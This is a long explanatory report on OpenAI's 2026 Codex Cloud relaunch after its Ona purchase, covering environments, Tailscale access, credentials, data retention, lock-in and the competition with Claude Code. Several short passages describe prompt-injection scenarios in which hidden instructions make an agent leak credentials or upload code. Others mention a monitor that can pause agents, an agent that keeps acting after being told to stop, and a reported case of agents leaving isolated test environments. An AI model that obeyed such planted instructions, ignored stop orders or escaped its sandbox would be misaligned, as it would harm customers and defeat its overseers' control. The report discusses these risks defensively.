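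OpenAI also had most of the parts before the deal closed. It had its own harness, the April software kit already supported sandboxes, and OpenAI says its hosted sandboxes use the infrastructure behind Codex and ChatGPT. Ona's runner and the self-hosted sandbox both keep a customer's machine connected to a service that someone else runs, but Anthropic's May release shows that a company could develop this design without Ona.

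The documented technical exchange went mostly the other way, from Codex into Ona's product. By 5 August, five days before the closing, messages that a user sent from another Codex program appeared in the matching Ona conversation.

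## The new Codex Cloud of September 2026

OpenAI announced the new Codex Cloud on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco, nineteen days after it released the Agents API. The company presented more than 20 products and features that day. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) lists Codex in the cloud because it let developers start or monitor coding tasks from a phone and let teams share development environments.

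In the new version of Codex Cloud, users can redirect the agent from a phone or another computer while it works, and Codex saves a task's unfinished files. At first, users could not correct the agent during a task, and a new task could not rely on uncommitted work from an earlier one. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, says "You can finally close your laptop now" (VeitB, 2026), but Codex Cloud had run on OpenAI's machines since May 2025, so tasks already continued while the user's computer was asleep.

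The service is available on the Plus, Pro, Business, Healthcare, Education and Enterprise plans, according to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026). The Free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, include Codex but not its cloud service, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

On 6 October, a week after the conference, Codex Cloud was still rolling out to accounts on Plus and higher plans, according to Tailscale, which sells private networking software. An employer's settings can also restrict who may use Codex Cloud.

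### Preparing an environment

In the new Codex Cloud, an environment is a prepared setup from which any number of tasks can start. It includes the repositories, tools, packages and access settings. CodeReport Global, whose guide follows OpenAI's documentation, describes how a user makes one:

1. The user creates an environment on the web or in the desktop app and selects the GitHub repositories it needs.
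2. Codex inspects the code to find out which programming languages, package versions, tools and services the project uses.
3. Codex prepares the setup and tests it. If something is missing, such as access to a package server, the user supplies it. The user can also ask for particular versions or commands.
4. The user reads Codex's report on the setup, checks the files, resolves anything unfinished and publishes the environment.
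5. Each new task then starts in its own isolated workspace, with the files of the published environment already in place.

In the spring, a team with unusual requirements had to write the setup script itself and save a separate configuration for each repository. Now Codex does most of this work, and one environment can include several repositories. If the bank keeps its login service in one repository and its password-checking library in another, an agent can edit both and test them together.

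Codex divides the preparation into an install script and a "start skill." The install script downloads packages and prepares other files the project needs. The start skill is a set of instructions for starting services, such as a test database, and checking that they are ready. The division makes sense because copying a disk copies a database's files but does not start the database.

For the project that contains auth.ts, the install script might download the exact package versions the project specifies. Codex might then run the tests and a program that checks the code for common errors. If the login tests were already failing, the developer could learn this from the setup report before an agent starts other work, and wouldn't blame the agent's changes for the failures.

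A user can share a published environment with colleagues through the "Who can use" setting. Colleagues can start tasks from it, but they cannot edit it or open each other's tasks. They may still have access to the prepared files and any shared credentials, so whoever publishes the environment has to check for private data first. For instance, a developer who copied real customer records into the test database would expose those records to everyone who used the environment.

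### What Codex saves, and for how long

Codex saves both the published environment and the files of each task. New tasks start from the environment, while existing tasks keep their own files, including uncommitted changes and any tools the agent installed.

Changing the environment does not alter tasks in progress. Suppose an agent has converted 300 of the 600 files in the bank's migration when a colleague republishes the environment with a newer version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript on servers. The migration continues with the old version, while tasks started after the change use the new one. This prevents a colleague's update from breaking a long job, but the agent may be testing its work on software the team no longer uses. Codex can also refresh the repositories in the background while keeping the packages it has already downloaded.

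Neither VeitB nor CodeReport Global gives a retention period for published environments or for task files. OpenAI recommends that users commit important work to the repository, because a saved task does not replace source control. With no stated limit, a team can reasonably leave a task overnight, but it would risk losing a month's work if the only copy were there.

Saving files does not keep programs running. If the virtual machine stops while an agent waits for an answer, a test database running on it would have to be restarted, though its files would remain.

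### Reaching a company's private network

An environment's network policy determines which internet addresses its tasks can reach. One option allows access only to package managers, the services developers download code libraries from. Another allows access only to sites the user names. A company's workspace-wide security settings can restrict access further.

None of these options makes a private database reachable, because it has no public address. For that, OpenAI added support for Tailscale, a virtual private network (VPN) that connects computers over encrypted links as if they were on one private network, wherever they are. At launch, it was the only VPN that Codex Cloud supported.

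Tailscale had no part in this and learned of it from the release. One of its engineers asked on Slack, "Did we work with OpenAI on this?", and nobody could confirm it. Avery Pennarun, Tailscale's chief executive, said there had been no partnership agreement or custom integration. Tailscale therefore treats a Codex Cloud machine as an ordinary device, and customers can control it with the rules they already use for laptops and servers.

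#### The key and the tag

To connect an environment, an administrator creates an authentication key in Tailscale and enters it in the environment's VPN settings. The key lets a machine join the network without a person logging in. OpenAI's instructions require two options on it:

- **Reusable.** Each task runs on its own machine, and every one of those machines has to join the network. A single-use key would work for the first task and fail for the next.
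- **Ephemeral.** Tailscale removes each machine from the network's list of devices after the machine goes offline. Without this option, a team that ran 50 tasks a day would soon have a list full of computers that no longer existed.

The word "ephemeral" refers to the machines. The key itself keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, and anyone who copies it before then could connect their own machine. Tailscale therefore advises customers to set an expiry date.

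Tailscale also tells administrators to attach a tag, such as "tag:codex", to the key. Every machine that joins with the key then carries that tag, and the administrator can write rules for it. Without a tag, the machines would have the same access as whoever created the key. That person is probably an administrator, so an agent fixing a login test might be able to reach the payroll system.

The tag has no effect until somebody writes rules for it. Tailscale's default policy lets every device on a network communicate with every other, so Codex could reach nearly everything on it. The bank would want a rule that lets machines tagged "codex" reach only the test database. Customers on Tailscale's Premium and Enterprise plans can also log network traffic to check what the agents connect to.

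#### What traffic gets through

Codex Cloud can make HTTP and HTTPS requests to machines on the Tailscale network. Programs that use other protocols have to send their traffic through a proxy with HTTP CONNECT. The program gives the proxy an address, and the proxy opens a connection to it and relays data in both directions without interpreting it. This works for protocols based on TCP, the standard method for reliable connections, including the protocols most databases use.

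Many database programs cannot make a CONNECT request themselves, so a developer would probably need a small helper program on the same machine to accept the database connection and forward it to the proxy. This is a common technique, and instructions for starting the helper would fit naturally in the start skill. But entering a Tailscale key may not be enough to make a team's login tests pass right away.

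There are several other restrictions:

- **Addresses.** Codex Cloud can reach private networks that use IPv4, the older and more common form of internet address. MagicDNS, which gives devices on a Tailscale network readable names, does not work. Neither does split DNS, which sends lookups of internal names to a company's own server. If the database is known only by an internal name, the project has to use its numeric address instead.
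- **Protocols.** UDP, which many video and voice programs use, does not work, and neither does ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command.
- **Incoming connections.** Other devices on the network cannot connect to the agent's machine. A developer cannot use Tailscale to open a test website that the agent has started there.
- **SSH.** Neither ordinary SSH nor Tailscale's own version works, so a developer cannot use Tailscale to log in to the agent's machine and finish a repair by hand.

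### How credentials reach a task

Codex Cloud offers two main ways to give a task a password or key. One is an environment variable, which still goes directly to the programs in the environment, so the agent can read it.

A network secret gives programs a placeholder instead of the real credential. When a program sends the placeholder to a service the user has approved, a proxy outside the program replaces it with the credential. If an instruction hidden in a package makes the agent send its credentials to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the placeholder. The agent can still misuse an approved service. If the credential permits deleting packages as well as downloading them, the proxy will supply it for either request.

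A network secret remains usable while the agent works, so if the agent needs another private package on the second day of a migration, it can download the package without waiting for an engineer to change the setup.

According to CodeReport Global, the substitution applies only to HTTPS on port 443, the standard port for secure web traffic. A database normally uses a different protocol, so its password has to be an environment variable, which the agent can read. The bank can limit the damage by creating a database account that can read only the test data.

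Users can also keep secrets in a personal vault, and sharing an environment does not share those secrets. A colleague who starts a task from a shared environment would presumably have to supply their own credential. This is less convenient than sharing one password, but it lets the service being accessed identify each user.

Network secrets also work poorly with cloud services such as Amazon's. A program normally uses Amazon's secret key to calculate a signature for each request and never sends the key. A program that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and replacing text in the request does not correct it. Ona avoided this problem by using OpenID Connect to exchange a signed token for temporary Amazon credentials. CodeReport Global describes no equivalent in Codex Cloud. Without one, a team could put a restricted Amazon key in an environment variable.

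### The old and new versions

| | Codex Cloud in spring 2026 | New Codex Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| **Setup** | The team saves a configuration for each repository and writes a script for anything beyond standard packages | Codex prepares and tests a setup for one or more repositories, and a person reviews and publishes it |
| **Secrets** | Available during setup, then deleted before the agent starts | Available throughout the task for approved HTTPS services, with the real value hidden from the agent |
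| **Network** | Agent offline by default, with optional access to approved sites | A policy for each environment, plus private networks through Tailscale |
| **Persistence** | Prepared container saved for up to 12 hours; unfinished work had to be committed | Published environment and each task's files both saved; retention period not given |
| **Devices** | Tasks started from the web, a phone, a code editor, the terminal or Slack | Tasks started, followed and redirected from the web, a phone or the desktop app |

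OpenAI may also have changed how it isolates tasks. Its Tailscale instructions mention "cloud task VMs," meaning virtual machines, whereas the old service used containers. A virtual machine would be safer for an agent that can reach a company's private network. But the wording is weak evidence, because users had also called the old service's saved containers a "VM cache."

### The bank's migration in the new service

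The new Codex Cloud removes most of the obstacles that would have stopped the bank's two-day migration in early May. If the code is in GitHub's cloud, the engineer can publish an environment with the login service and its shared library, then run the whole migration as one task. Codex keeps the half-converted files, so the agent doesn't have to divide the job into 30 pieces to protect its work. The engineer can check on the agent from her phone that evening and tell it to leave the password-reset pages until last.

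With Tailscale, a helper program and the database's numeric address, the agent can also run the login tests against a realistic copy of the user database and find the old password format that tests on invented accounts would have missed.

The engineer still has to ask the security team to let machines managed by OpenAI join the bank's network, which the team may dislike. This is a smaller request than opening the database to the internet, because the tag can restrict those machines to one address. But the bank's source code and the test data the agent reads would be on OpenAI's machines during the job. A bank that forbids this would still need a self-hosted sandbox or Ona's runner.

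### What early users reported

The launch attracted little detailed comment. VeitB's announcement had two replies by 1 October. One user asked OpenAI to let people move between the terminal version of Codex and the cloud without handing a task over. The other wrote "Love it!" but found the launch video surreal. In *Vibe Check*, a review of the conference, Shipper (2026) did not include Codex Cloud among the five launches he thought mattered most.

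OpenAI promised "less setup and faster starts" but gave no figures. The Elixir developer whose project took at least 13 minutes to prepare would probably notice the biggest difference, because Codex could do that preparation once, before the environment is published. A small project whose packages install in 20 seconds has much less to gain.

Vercel, a web hosting company and OpenAI partner, published an example in which Codex migrates a project from one dependency to another. The example shows the kind of limited task the service can do, but CodeReport Global points out that a partner's demonstration is not an independent benchmark.

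During automatic setup, Codex might, for example, choose a package version that passes the tests but differs from the one the company runs in production. Every task started from that environment would then use the wrong version. The review before publication is meant to catch such errors, but a developer who has just watched all the tests pass may not read the report closely.

### Dots and other persistent computers

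At the conference, OpenAI also announced Dots, which are always-on agents in ChatGPT. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to see what the Dot is doing. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that Dots run on GPT-6 Astra and can use more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. Owners can message or call a Dot in ChatGPT, or reach it through Slack and Microsoft Teams. With permission, a Dot can also work directly on the owner's laptop.

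A Codex task begins with a request and ends with a change for someone to review. A Dot also looks for work when nobody has given it a task. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI's staff use Dots to investigate bugs as soon as someone reports them in Slack.

An agent that can read its owner's email and act without being asked could do a lot of harm, so OpenAI limits what it can do on its own. While a Dot is looking for work, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only. Actions that could affect an account or share information must pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. OpenAI still tells owners to check important work.

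OpenAI only previewed a related product at the conference, but companies can try it. An employer gives a specialist agent its own identity and credentials for one job, such as processing invoices, and OpenAI's engineers help define the agent's responsibilities. The separate identity should let an investigator tell the agent's actions from an employee's, which was difficult in Ona's audit log. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to let companies manage these agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's set of governance and security controls.

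Shipper tested a Dot for a few days before the launch, found it too buggy to recommend and suggested that most people wait a week or two for fixes. It dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often could not connect to the browser in the ChatGPT app. He and the agent both became confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a separate ChatGPT conversation. Even so, he found himself using it instead of starting new Codex conversations. OpenAI began releasing Dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers on the day of the conference, though some had to wait.

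By the end of August, the cloud version of ChatGPT Work also had persistent storage. OpenAI had announced the product on 9 July for reports, presentations and other office tasks. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) reports that the cloud sessions share one set of saved files, so a spreadsheet made on Monday is still available on Thursday. Codex Cloud keeps each task's files separate. This is less convenient for building on earlier results, but a corrupted package or malicious file from one coding task does not carry over to the next.

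### Whether Ona's technology is in it

OpenAI's forum announcement does not mention Ona, and neither do Tailscale's and CodeReport Global's descriptions of the documentation. As with the Agents API, any connection to Ona is inferred from timing and similarity.

The inference is somewhat stronger for the new Codex Cloud than for the Agents API. OpenAI launched Codex Cloud 50 days after the purchase closed, compared with 31 days for the Agents API, and Ona's engineers were supposed to join the Codex team to do this kind of work. Codex Cloud also more closely resembles Ona's product, which already let customers prepare a workspace in advance, start isolated environments from it, keep an agent's unfinished files and direct the work from a phone.

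But Codex Cloud differs from Ona in the features that most set Ona apart. Ona's runner created environments inside the customer's own cloud account, where they could reach private services without a VPN. Codex Cloud runs on machines that OpenAI manages and reaches private services through Tailscale. Ona kept workspace descriptions in the repository, in the Dev Container format, while Codex inspects the code to work out the setup.

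OpenAI also had reasons and resources to build the service without Ona. It had prepared and saved containers for Codex since 2025, and in February 2026 it was already developing cloud triggers for scheduled jobs. Ona's engineers may have helped finish the new Codex Cloud or improved its design, but 50 days is a short time to build such a service from scratch.

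## What customers control and what OpenAI controls

When OpenAI announced the purchase in June, it promised organizations "greater control over their infrastructure, data, and security boundaries." By December 2026, a company that wanted a cloud agent to work on its private systems could run Ona's platform in its own cloud account, connect its own machine to the Agents API, or give the new Codex Cloud access to its network. What OpenAI controls differs with each option.

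| | Ona in the customer's cloud | Self-hosted sandbox | New Codex Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where commands run** | Virtual machines in the customer's cloud account | A machine the customer supplies | Virtual machines that OpenAI manages |
| **Where the harness and model run** | Codex harness in the customer's environment; model at OpenAI or on Amazon Bedrock | Both at OpenAI | Both at OpenAI |
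| **Files and conversation history** | Files in the customer's account; storage of conversations unclear | Files on the customer's machine; history at OpenAI until the customer deletes it | Both at OpenAI |
| **Who holds credentials** | The customer's runner holds repository credentials; the customer's cloud can issue temporary ones | The customer, unless it uses OpenAI's vault | OpenAI stores those that users enter |
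| **Who sees the logs** | The customer's administrators can read and export Ona's audit log | The customer logs its own machine and network; the session record is at OpenAI, and the customer can read it | Users see their own tasks; the customer can log traffic on its private network |
| **Another company's model** | Only over older connections or, presumably, by running another agent in the environment | No | No |

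OpenAI has kept its promise best on infrastructure. A company that uses Ona or supplies its own sandbox chooses the machine's location and size, decides what it can access, and can shut it down at any time.

Data is harder for customers to control. When OpenAI updated its software kit for agents in April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* said that managed services are simpler to deploy but limit where agents run and how they use sensitive data. OpenAI released its own managed service five months later. The self-hosted sandbox removes the limit on where commands run, but it does much less about the limit on how agents use sensitive data.

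### One repair, and where the data goes

Suppose the bank's login service starts rejecting some customers after an upgrade. The agent needs packages from the bank's internal package store to build the service, and a database of test accounts to test it. The bank connects the Agents API to a virtual machine that is inside the bank's network and already has the repository on it.

The engineer's request and the bank's standing instructions go to OpenAI. The model outputs a command to install the packages, and the machine downloads them directly from the package store, using a password the bank has stored on the machine. The packages stay in the bank's network. OpenAI receives what the installer prints, such as package names, version numbers and perhaps the store's internal address. If the installation fails and the agent prints the settings file to find out why, OpenAI receives the password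 too. Using a temporary token instead would make that exposure less serious.

The model then outputs a command to search for the code that checks passwords, followed by commands to open three of the service's 600 files. OpenAI receives the full text of those three files, plus any lines from other files that the search returned. If the fault seems to be in an internal package, the agent may also open that package's source code.

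The tests query the database inside the bank's network. If the database has 200,000 accounts and the agent counts the ones that fail to log in, OpenAI receives one number. If the agent prints 20 of the failing accounts to see what they have in common, OpenAI receives those 20 records. An agent looking for an old password format would probably need to print records, so it matters a great deal whether the accounts are real or invented.

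The model writes the corrected code. The machine saves it and pushes it to the bank's code server, where an engineer reviews it. At the end, the bank has the repository, the packages, the database and its own network logs. OpenAI has a record of the session, including the request, the commands and their output.

If the bank uses Ona with Bedrock instead, mostly the same text leaves the environment, but it goes to Amazon, which already hosts the bank's systems. If the bank uses Codex Cloud, OpenAI's machines hold a copy of the whole repository and the installed packages, and Codex saves both between sessions. The database and the package store stay with the bank.

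### Why local execution does not keep code private

Encryption protects the code on its way to OpenAI, but OpenAI's servers have to decrypt it because the computer running a language model needs the prompt in readable form.

Running commands locally can therefore reduce how much code leaves the network, but not prevent code from leaving. In the login repair, the reduction is large because OpenAI sees only three of the 600 files. In a two-day migration of the same service, the reduction might be close to zero because the agent would eventually open nearly every file.

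A bank can reduce the exposure further by filling the test database with invented accounts, having the tests print only the type of error, or using file permissions to keep the agent out of the bank's most sensitive code. Each of these measures also withholds information the agent might need. The bank has to rely on OpenAI's commitments about how it will handle whatever the agent does read.

### How long OpenAI keeps the data

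Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its APIs unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety investigation requires it. It also stores the data a service needs to continue a job. For the Agents API, that data remains until the customer deletes it, so a bank that never deletes old sessions would leave a growing amount of its code stored at OpenAI.

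OpenAI approves some customers for Zero Data Retention, but this does not cover the Agents API, presumably because OpenAI must store a session's history to resume it later.

A bank that requires zero retention can run the harness itself and call the models through OpenAI's Responses API, which does qualify for zero retention. The terminal version of Codex, as Bolin described it in January, already suited this setup because it sent the full history with every call. The bank would have to store sessions and recover them after a failure, which is much of the work the Agents API is meant to take over.

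Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to end zero retention on a model for a particular customer after giving written notice.

Zero retention makes some misuse hard to detect because it only becomes visible across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the related example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The company's answer is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems review related requests together while the content stays in storage the customer controls. In August OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but do not see the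 content.

The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. As of November, the Agents API was not eligible for this arrangement either, even though OpenAI cited longer agent tasks as one reason for building it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A bank that calls OpenAI's models directly can therefore get better retention terms than Anthropic offered in August. It loses that advantage if it uses the Agents API, because OpenAI keeps abuse logs for the same 30 days and the session history for longer.

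Codex Cloud is part of ChatGPT, which has its own data retention rules. In May, OpenAI offered companies zero retention for the terminal and editor versions of Codex and said that retention otherwise followed ChatGPT Enterprise policies. According to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory, a workspace's administrators decide how long to keep data, with a minimum of 90 days, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. If the same terms cover the new Codex Cloud, a bank could not set its tasks to be deleted after a week.

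OpenAI has let administrators delete the older service's environments since October 2025. But in June 2026 a user complained in the forum post *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history* that people could only archive past sessions, not delete them, even though the sessions might contain error messages and details of private code. The complaint predates the September relaunch, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since.

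### Where OpenAI keeps it

The United States is the only place to which OpenAI can confine the Agents API's data. A drug company in Frankfurt could therefore put its sandbox in Frankfurt and still have no assurance that the session history, including the text of every file the agent opened, would stay in Europe.

OpenAI's other interfaces offer more choice. Its data policy lists ten regions. In seven, including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, OpenAI commits only to storing content locally and may process it elsewhere. It offers regional processing in the United States, in Europe and, for a few models, in the United Arab Emirates. Regions outside the United States require approval, and regional service costs 10% more for models released since 5 March 2026. The drug company could therefore have its requests processed in Europe if it ran the harness itself, while a sovereign wealth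 fund in Singapore could get local storage but not local processing.

### Who sets the security boundary

With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer decides what the machine can reach, but OpenAI's harness sends the commands, which run with whatever access the customer has granted. An attacker who took over a session at OpenAI's end could send commands with the same access. Ona removes that risk by putting the harness inside the customer's environment, although the customer still depends on Ona's management plane for policies and sign-in.

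OpenAI offers an automatic review that adds a second barrier within a customer's machine. It starts from a setting called "workspace-write," which lets the agent change files only in its working folder, and it restricts network access. This works only if the bank's container allows Codex to create its own sandbox. *OpenAI Acquires Ona (Formerly Gitpod)* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Ona's environments as another layer around the same Codex controls.

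Layered controls are useful because any one of them can fail. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had left supposedly isolated test environments in July, so a bank should limit what an agent could do with the credentials it holds if it got out of its sandbox.

With Codex Cloud, the bank manages less of the boundary. It can restrict what OpenAI's machines reach inside its network, but OpenAI isolates those machines from each other and stores the secrets. Since an update on 2 December, Codex Cloud can use OpenID Connect together with Tailscale to reach private databases, according to DoNews' *OpenAI升级Codex Cloud* (2026), a short, automatically written item on a Chinese technology site. This may let customers replace some long-lived keys with temporary credentials, as Ona's customers already could. The update also permits work with American health data under a signed agreement. In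 May, OpenAI allowed such work only when Codex ran locally.

### The lock-in argument

TIC's en la Web's *OpenAI compra Ona* (2026), a Spanish commentary published the day after the June announcement, argues that OpenAI is selling customers control over their cloud while its real interest is that they never leave its orchestration. The commentary considers this worse than dependence on a database vendor, because a company that leaves an agent provider has to move more than its data. It also has to replace workflows, credentials and context built up over days of work, which is harder the more it has customized the agent's environment.

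Owning the machines does little to weaken this argument. Suppose the bank has 40 nightly automations after a year of using Ona. It could move them to another cloud provider fairly quickly, but the work it has done to set them up would make leaving OpenAI harder. Its engineers have spent the year correcting the instructions until GPT models follow them reliably, and its access rules rely on tokens that Ona signs. If the bank also uses the Agents API, OpenAI stores the histories of its unfinished jobs, and another company's harness probably could not resume them.

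Events since June give the criticism some support. The commentary predicted exclusive integrations, and by November Ona normally accepted new model connections only to OpenAI and Amazon. Customers who had chosen Ona as a neutral supplier lost options, though OpenAI is not solely responsible, since the restrictions began when Anthropic withdrew its models.

The commentary is less convincing in its warning that the hidden cost will shift from the model to the environment that keeps the agent running. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer pays its own supplier for the machine and can switch to another without changing the agent, because it can keep the same folder layout and tools. Competition between suppliers should hold down the cost of machines, though the other parts of the environment are harder to replace.

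Coder sells software for running developers' workspaces on a company's own infrastructure. In a post dated 2 July, Coder (2026) asked OpenAI to let companies run the full version of Codex, including its background agents, on infrastructure they trust, as Cursor already did. It complained that Codex users had to choose between their laptops and OpenAI's cloud, where each repository got a single container with no connection to internal networks.

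Coder would profit directly if OpenAI agreed, and it made the choice sound starker than it was. Remote SSH had let the Codex desktop app work on company machines since May, when OpenAI (2026) also announced a partnership with Dell to bring Codex into companies' own data centers. Coder also wrote that regulated organizations cannot send code to a third party's cloud, yet its own most common setup runs on Amazon's cloud and can call the model there. Coder seems to mean that companies want to use suppliers they have already approved, which is reasonable.

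OpenAI has since granted part of the request by letting developers who build on the Agents API use their own machines. People who use Codex Cloud in ChatGPT still run their work on OpenAI's machines.

The open-source harness is a better reply to the lock-in argument. OpenAI announced at DevDay that it was open-sourcing the framework behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event. A company can read the code to see how the harness assembles prompts and handles approvals. It can also run the harness on its own servers and keep using a version it likes after OpenAI has replaced it. OpenAI's software kit gives customers similar independence because their own application runs the harness and can keep the session history.

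The open code does not include the GPT models, the service that stores sessions for the Agents API, or Ona's management plane. Switching models may also make the agent worse. Help Net Security notes that frameworks designed to work with any model often fail to get the most out of the best ones, and a harness built around GPT models might not get the most out of Claude.

Running the harness also takes engineers. A bank can assign a team to it if the drawbacks of depending on OpenAI become too great. The Spanish commentary describes a different customer, the owner of an online shop who has just switched on an AI plugin and does not know where its code runs. That owner can realistically choose only between the service OpenAI hosts and a competitor's.

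## Codex, Claude Code and their rivals through 2026

When OpenAI announced the Ona purchase in June 2026, outsiders could not tell whether Codex or Claude Code was bigger, because OpenAI and Anthropic published different kinds of numbers. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex. Anthropic had published revenue for Claude Code. It did not disclose the number of users, as 杨 noted in *OpenAI收购云环境初创公司Ona，强化AI编程助手Codex竞争力*, a Chinese report on the deal. Codex's revenue would be hard to isolate, since OpenAI sells it mostly as part of ChatGPT subscriptions.

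Claude Code's revenue figure was annualized, meaning a recent period's revenue was scaled up to a full year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 1 June that it had passed $2.5 billion, but an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said it had already exceeded that in February. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts it above $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June, without giving a source. These numbers are at least plausible, since Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's total annualized revenue at $47 billion in late May, and $14 billion would be about 30% of that.

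Both companies were also preparing to go public. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and OpenAI submitted its own a week later, three days before it announced the Ona deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI's valuation for the first time.

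### Users and revenue since June

Codex took more than a month to grow from 5 million weekly users to 6 million, which it reached on 12 July. It had 9 million by 16 July and 20 million by 21 August.

The later user numbers are hard to compare with June's because from 9 July OpenAI combined the counts for Codex and ChatGPT Work. That day it launched ChatGPT Work, released its GPT-5.6 model and moved the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticized OpenAI for not explaining what a person had to do to count as active, or how many were existing ChatGPT users trying the new features for the first time. Someone who used ChatGPT Work once to make a slide deck may count the same as an engineer who ran Codex all week.

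OpenAI also gave away a lot of usage. At 6 million users, it reset everyone's limits and suspended the cap on usage per five-hour period for three paid plans. It reset limits again at 7 million and 8 million. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* (董) reports that traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours of the launch. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%.

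TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, estimated that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, according to 虎嗅网. That suggests Codex was gaining ground, but growth rates do not show which product was larger.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the 12 months to September.

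An amended prospectus a week later added third-quarter results. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Sacra's analyst profile of the company, *Anthropic*. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October.

These totals cover everything Anthropic sells, so they cannot be compared with a count of Codex users. Total revenue is the closest like-for-like comparison between the two companies. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to 虎嗅网. It was the first quarter in which Anthropic was ahead.

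Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI does not expect to list until 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders will know much less about its business than about Anthropic's.

### How Claude Code runs work in the cloud

Anthropic released the terminal version of Claude Code in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released Codex. OpenAI offered a cloud version first, in May 2025. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code on the web, followed in October, and in July 2026 Anthropic still called it a research preview.

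A user can start a cloud session from a browser, a phone, the desktop app or the terminal, or schedule one as a "routine." Each session runs on a virtual machine with about four virtual processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 30 gigabytes of disk space. For bigger jobs, Anthropic tells users to run Claude Code on their own hardware and control it remotely. Users cannot log in to the cloud machine, so an engineer who wants to restart a test database has to ask the agent to do it.

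The team's setup script runs the first time somebody starts a session in an environment. Anthropic then saves a copy of the disk, and later sessions start from that copy without running the script again. The copy lasts about seven days, compared with the 12 hours that Codex Cloud kept its containers in the spring. Anthropic also makes a new copy if the team changes the script or the list of permitted sites.

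The script should finish within about five minutes, or Anthropic may not be able to save the copy. The Elixir project that needed 13 minutes in Codex Cloud would have trouble here too. Its developer could run several installations at once, or move a slow download into a separate script that runs in the background after the agent starts.

PostgreSQL and Redis, two common databases, come installed on every machine, but the agent has to start them in each session.

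#### Network levels

Each environment has one of four levels of network access:

| Level | What the session can reach |
|---|---|
| **None** | No outside sites through the session's own network |
| **Trusted** (the default) | An approved list, including package registries, GitHub and the main cloud platforms |
| **Custom** | Sites the user lists, with or without the approved list |
| **Full** | Any site |

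Even at "None," a session can still reach Anthropic's models, and it can reach GitHub through a separate proxy. Connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as a team's ticketing system, also keep working because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. A team that wants to isolate an agent has to remove its connectors as well.

The default level is convenient but gives less protection than its name suggests. Its approved list includes every address under amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, where anyone can rent storage. If a malicious instruction tricked the agent into uploading source code to an attacker's storage there, the list alone would not stop it. All internet traffic also passes through a security proxy that filters content, which might block the upload, and records the names of the sites requested, which could at least help an investigator afterward.

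Administrators can create an environment for the whole organization, but members can choose their own. As of July, administrators could not impose one list of approved sites on everyone's environments. Ona's customers could restrict ordinary members to approved projects, and the new Codex Cloud has security settings that cover a company's whole workspace.

Claude Code makes an agent's work easy to trace. By default, each commit it makes in the cloud links to the session. If a faulty change to auth.ts breaks the login page, a reviewer can open that link and see which commands the agent ran and what it found.

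#### Private systems and Managed Agents

As of July, the bank's migration would not have worked in this service because the machine cannot reach the bank's private database, even with a custom list of sites.

For such a job, the bank could connect its own sandbox to Claude Managed Agents, an option available since May 2026. Anthropic runs the harness, so the text of any file the agent opens still leaves the bank's network, as it does with OpenAI's Agents API.

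Managed Agents costs 8 cents for each hour a session is active, on top of the normal model charge, according to Sacra. If the bank's migration kept a session active for 48 hours, that would add $3.84. The same amount buys fewer than 200,000 output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from Claude Opus 5.5. An agent rewriting 600 files could easily produce more than that, so the model would probably cost far more than the session.

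### Cursor, GitHub, Google and Amazon

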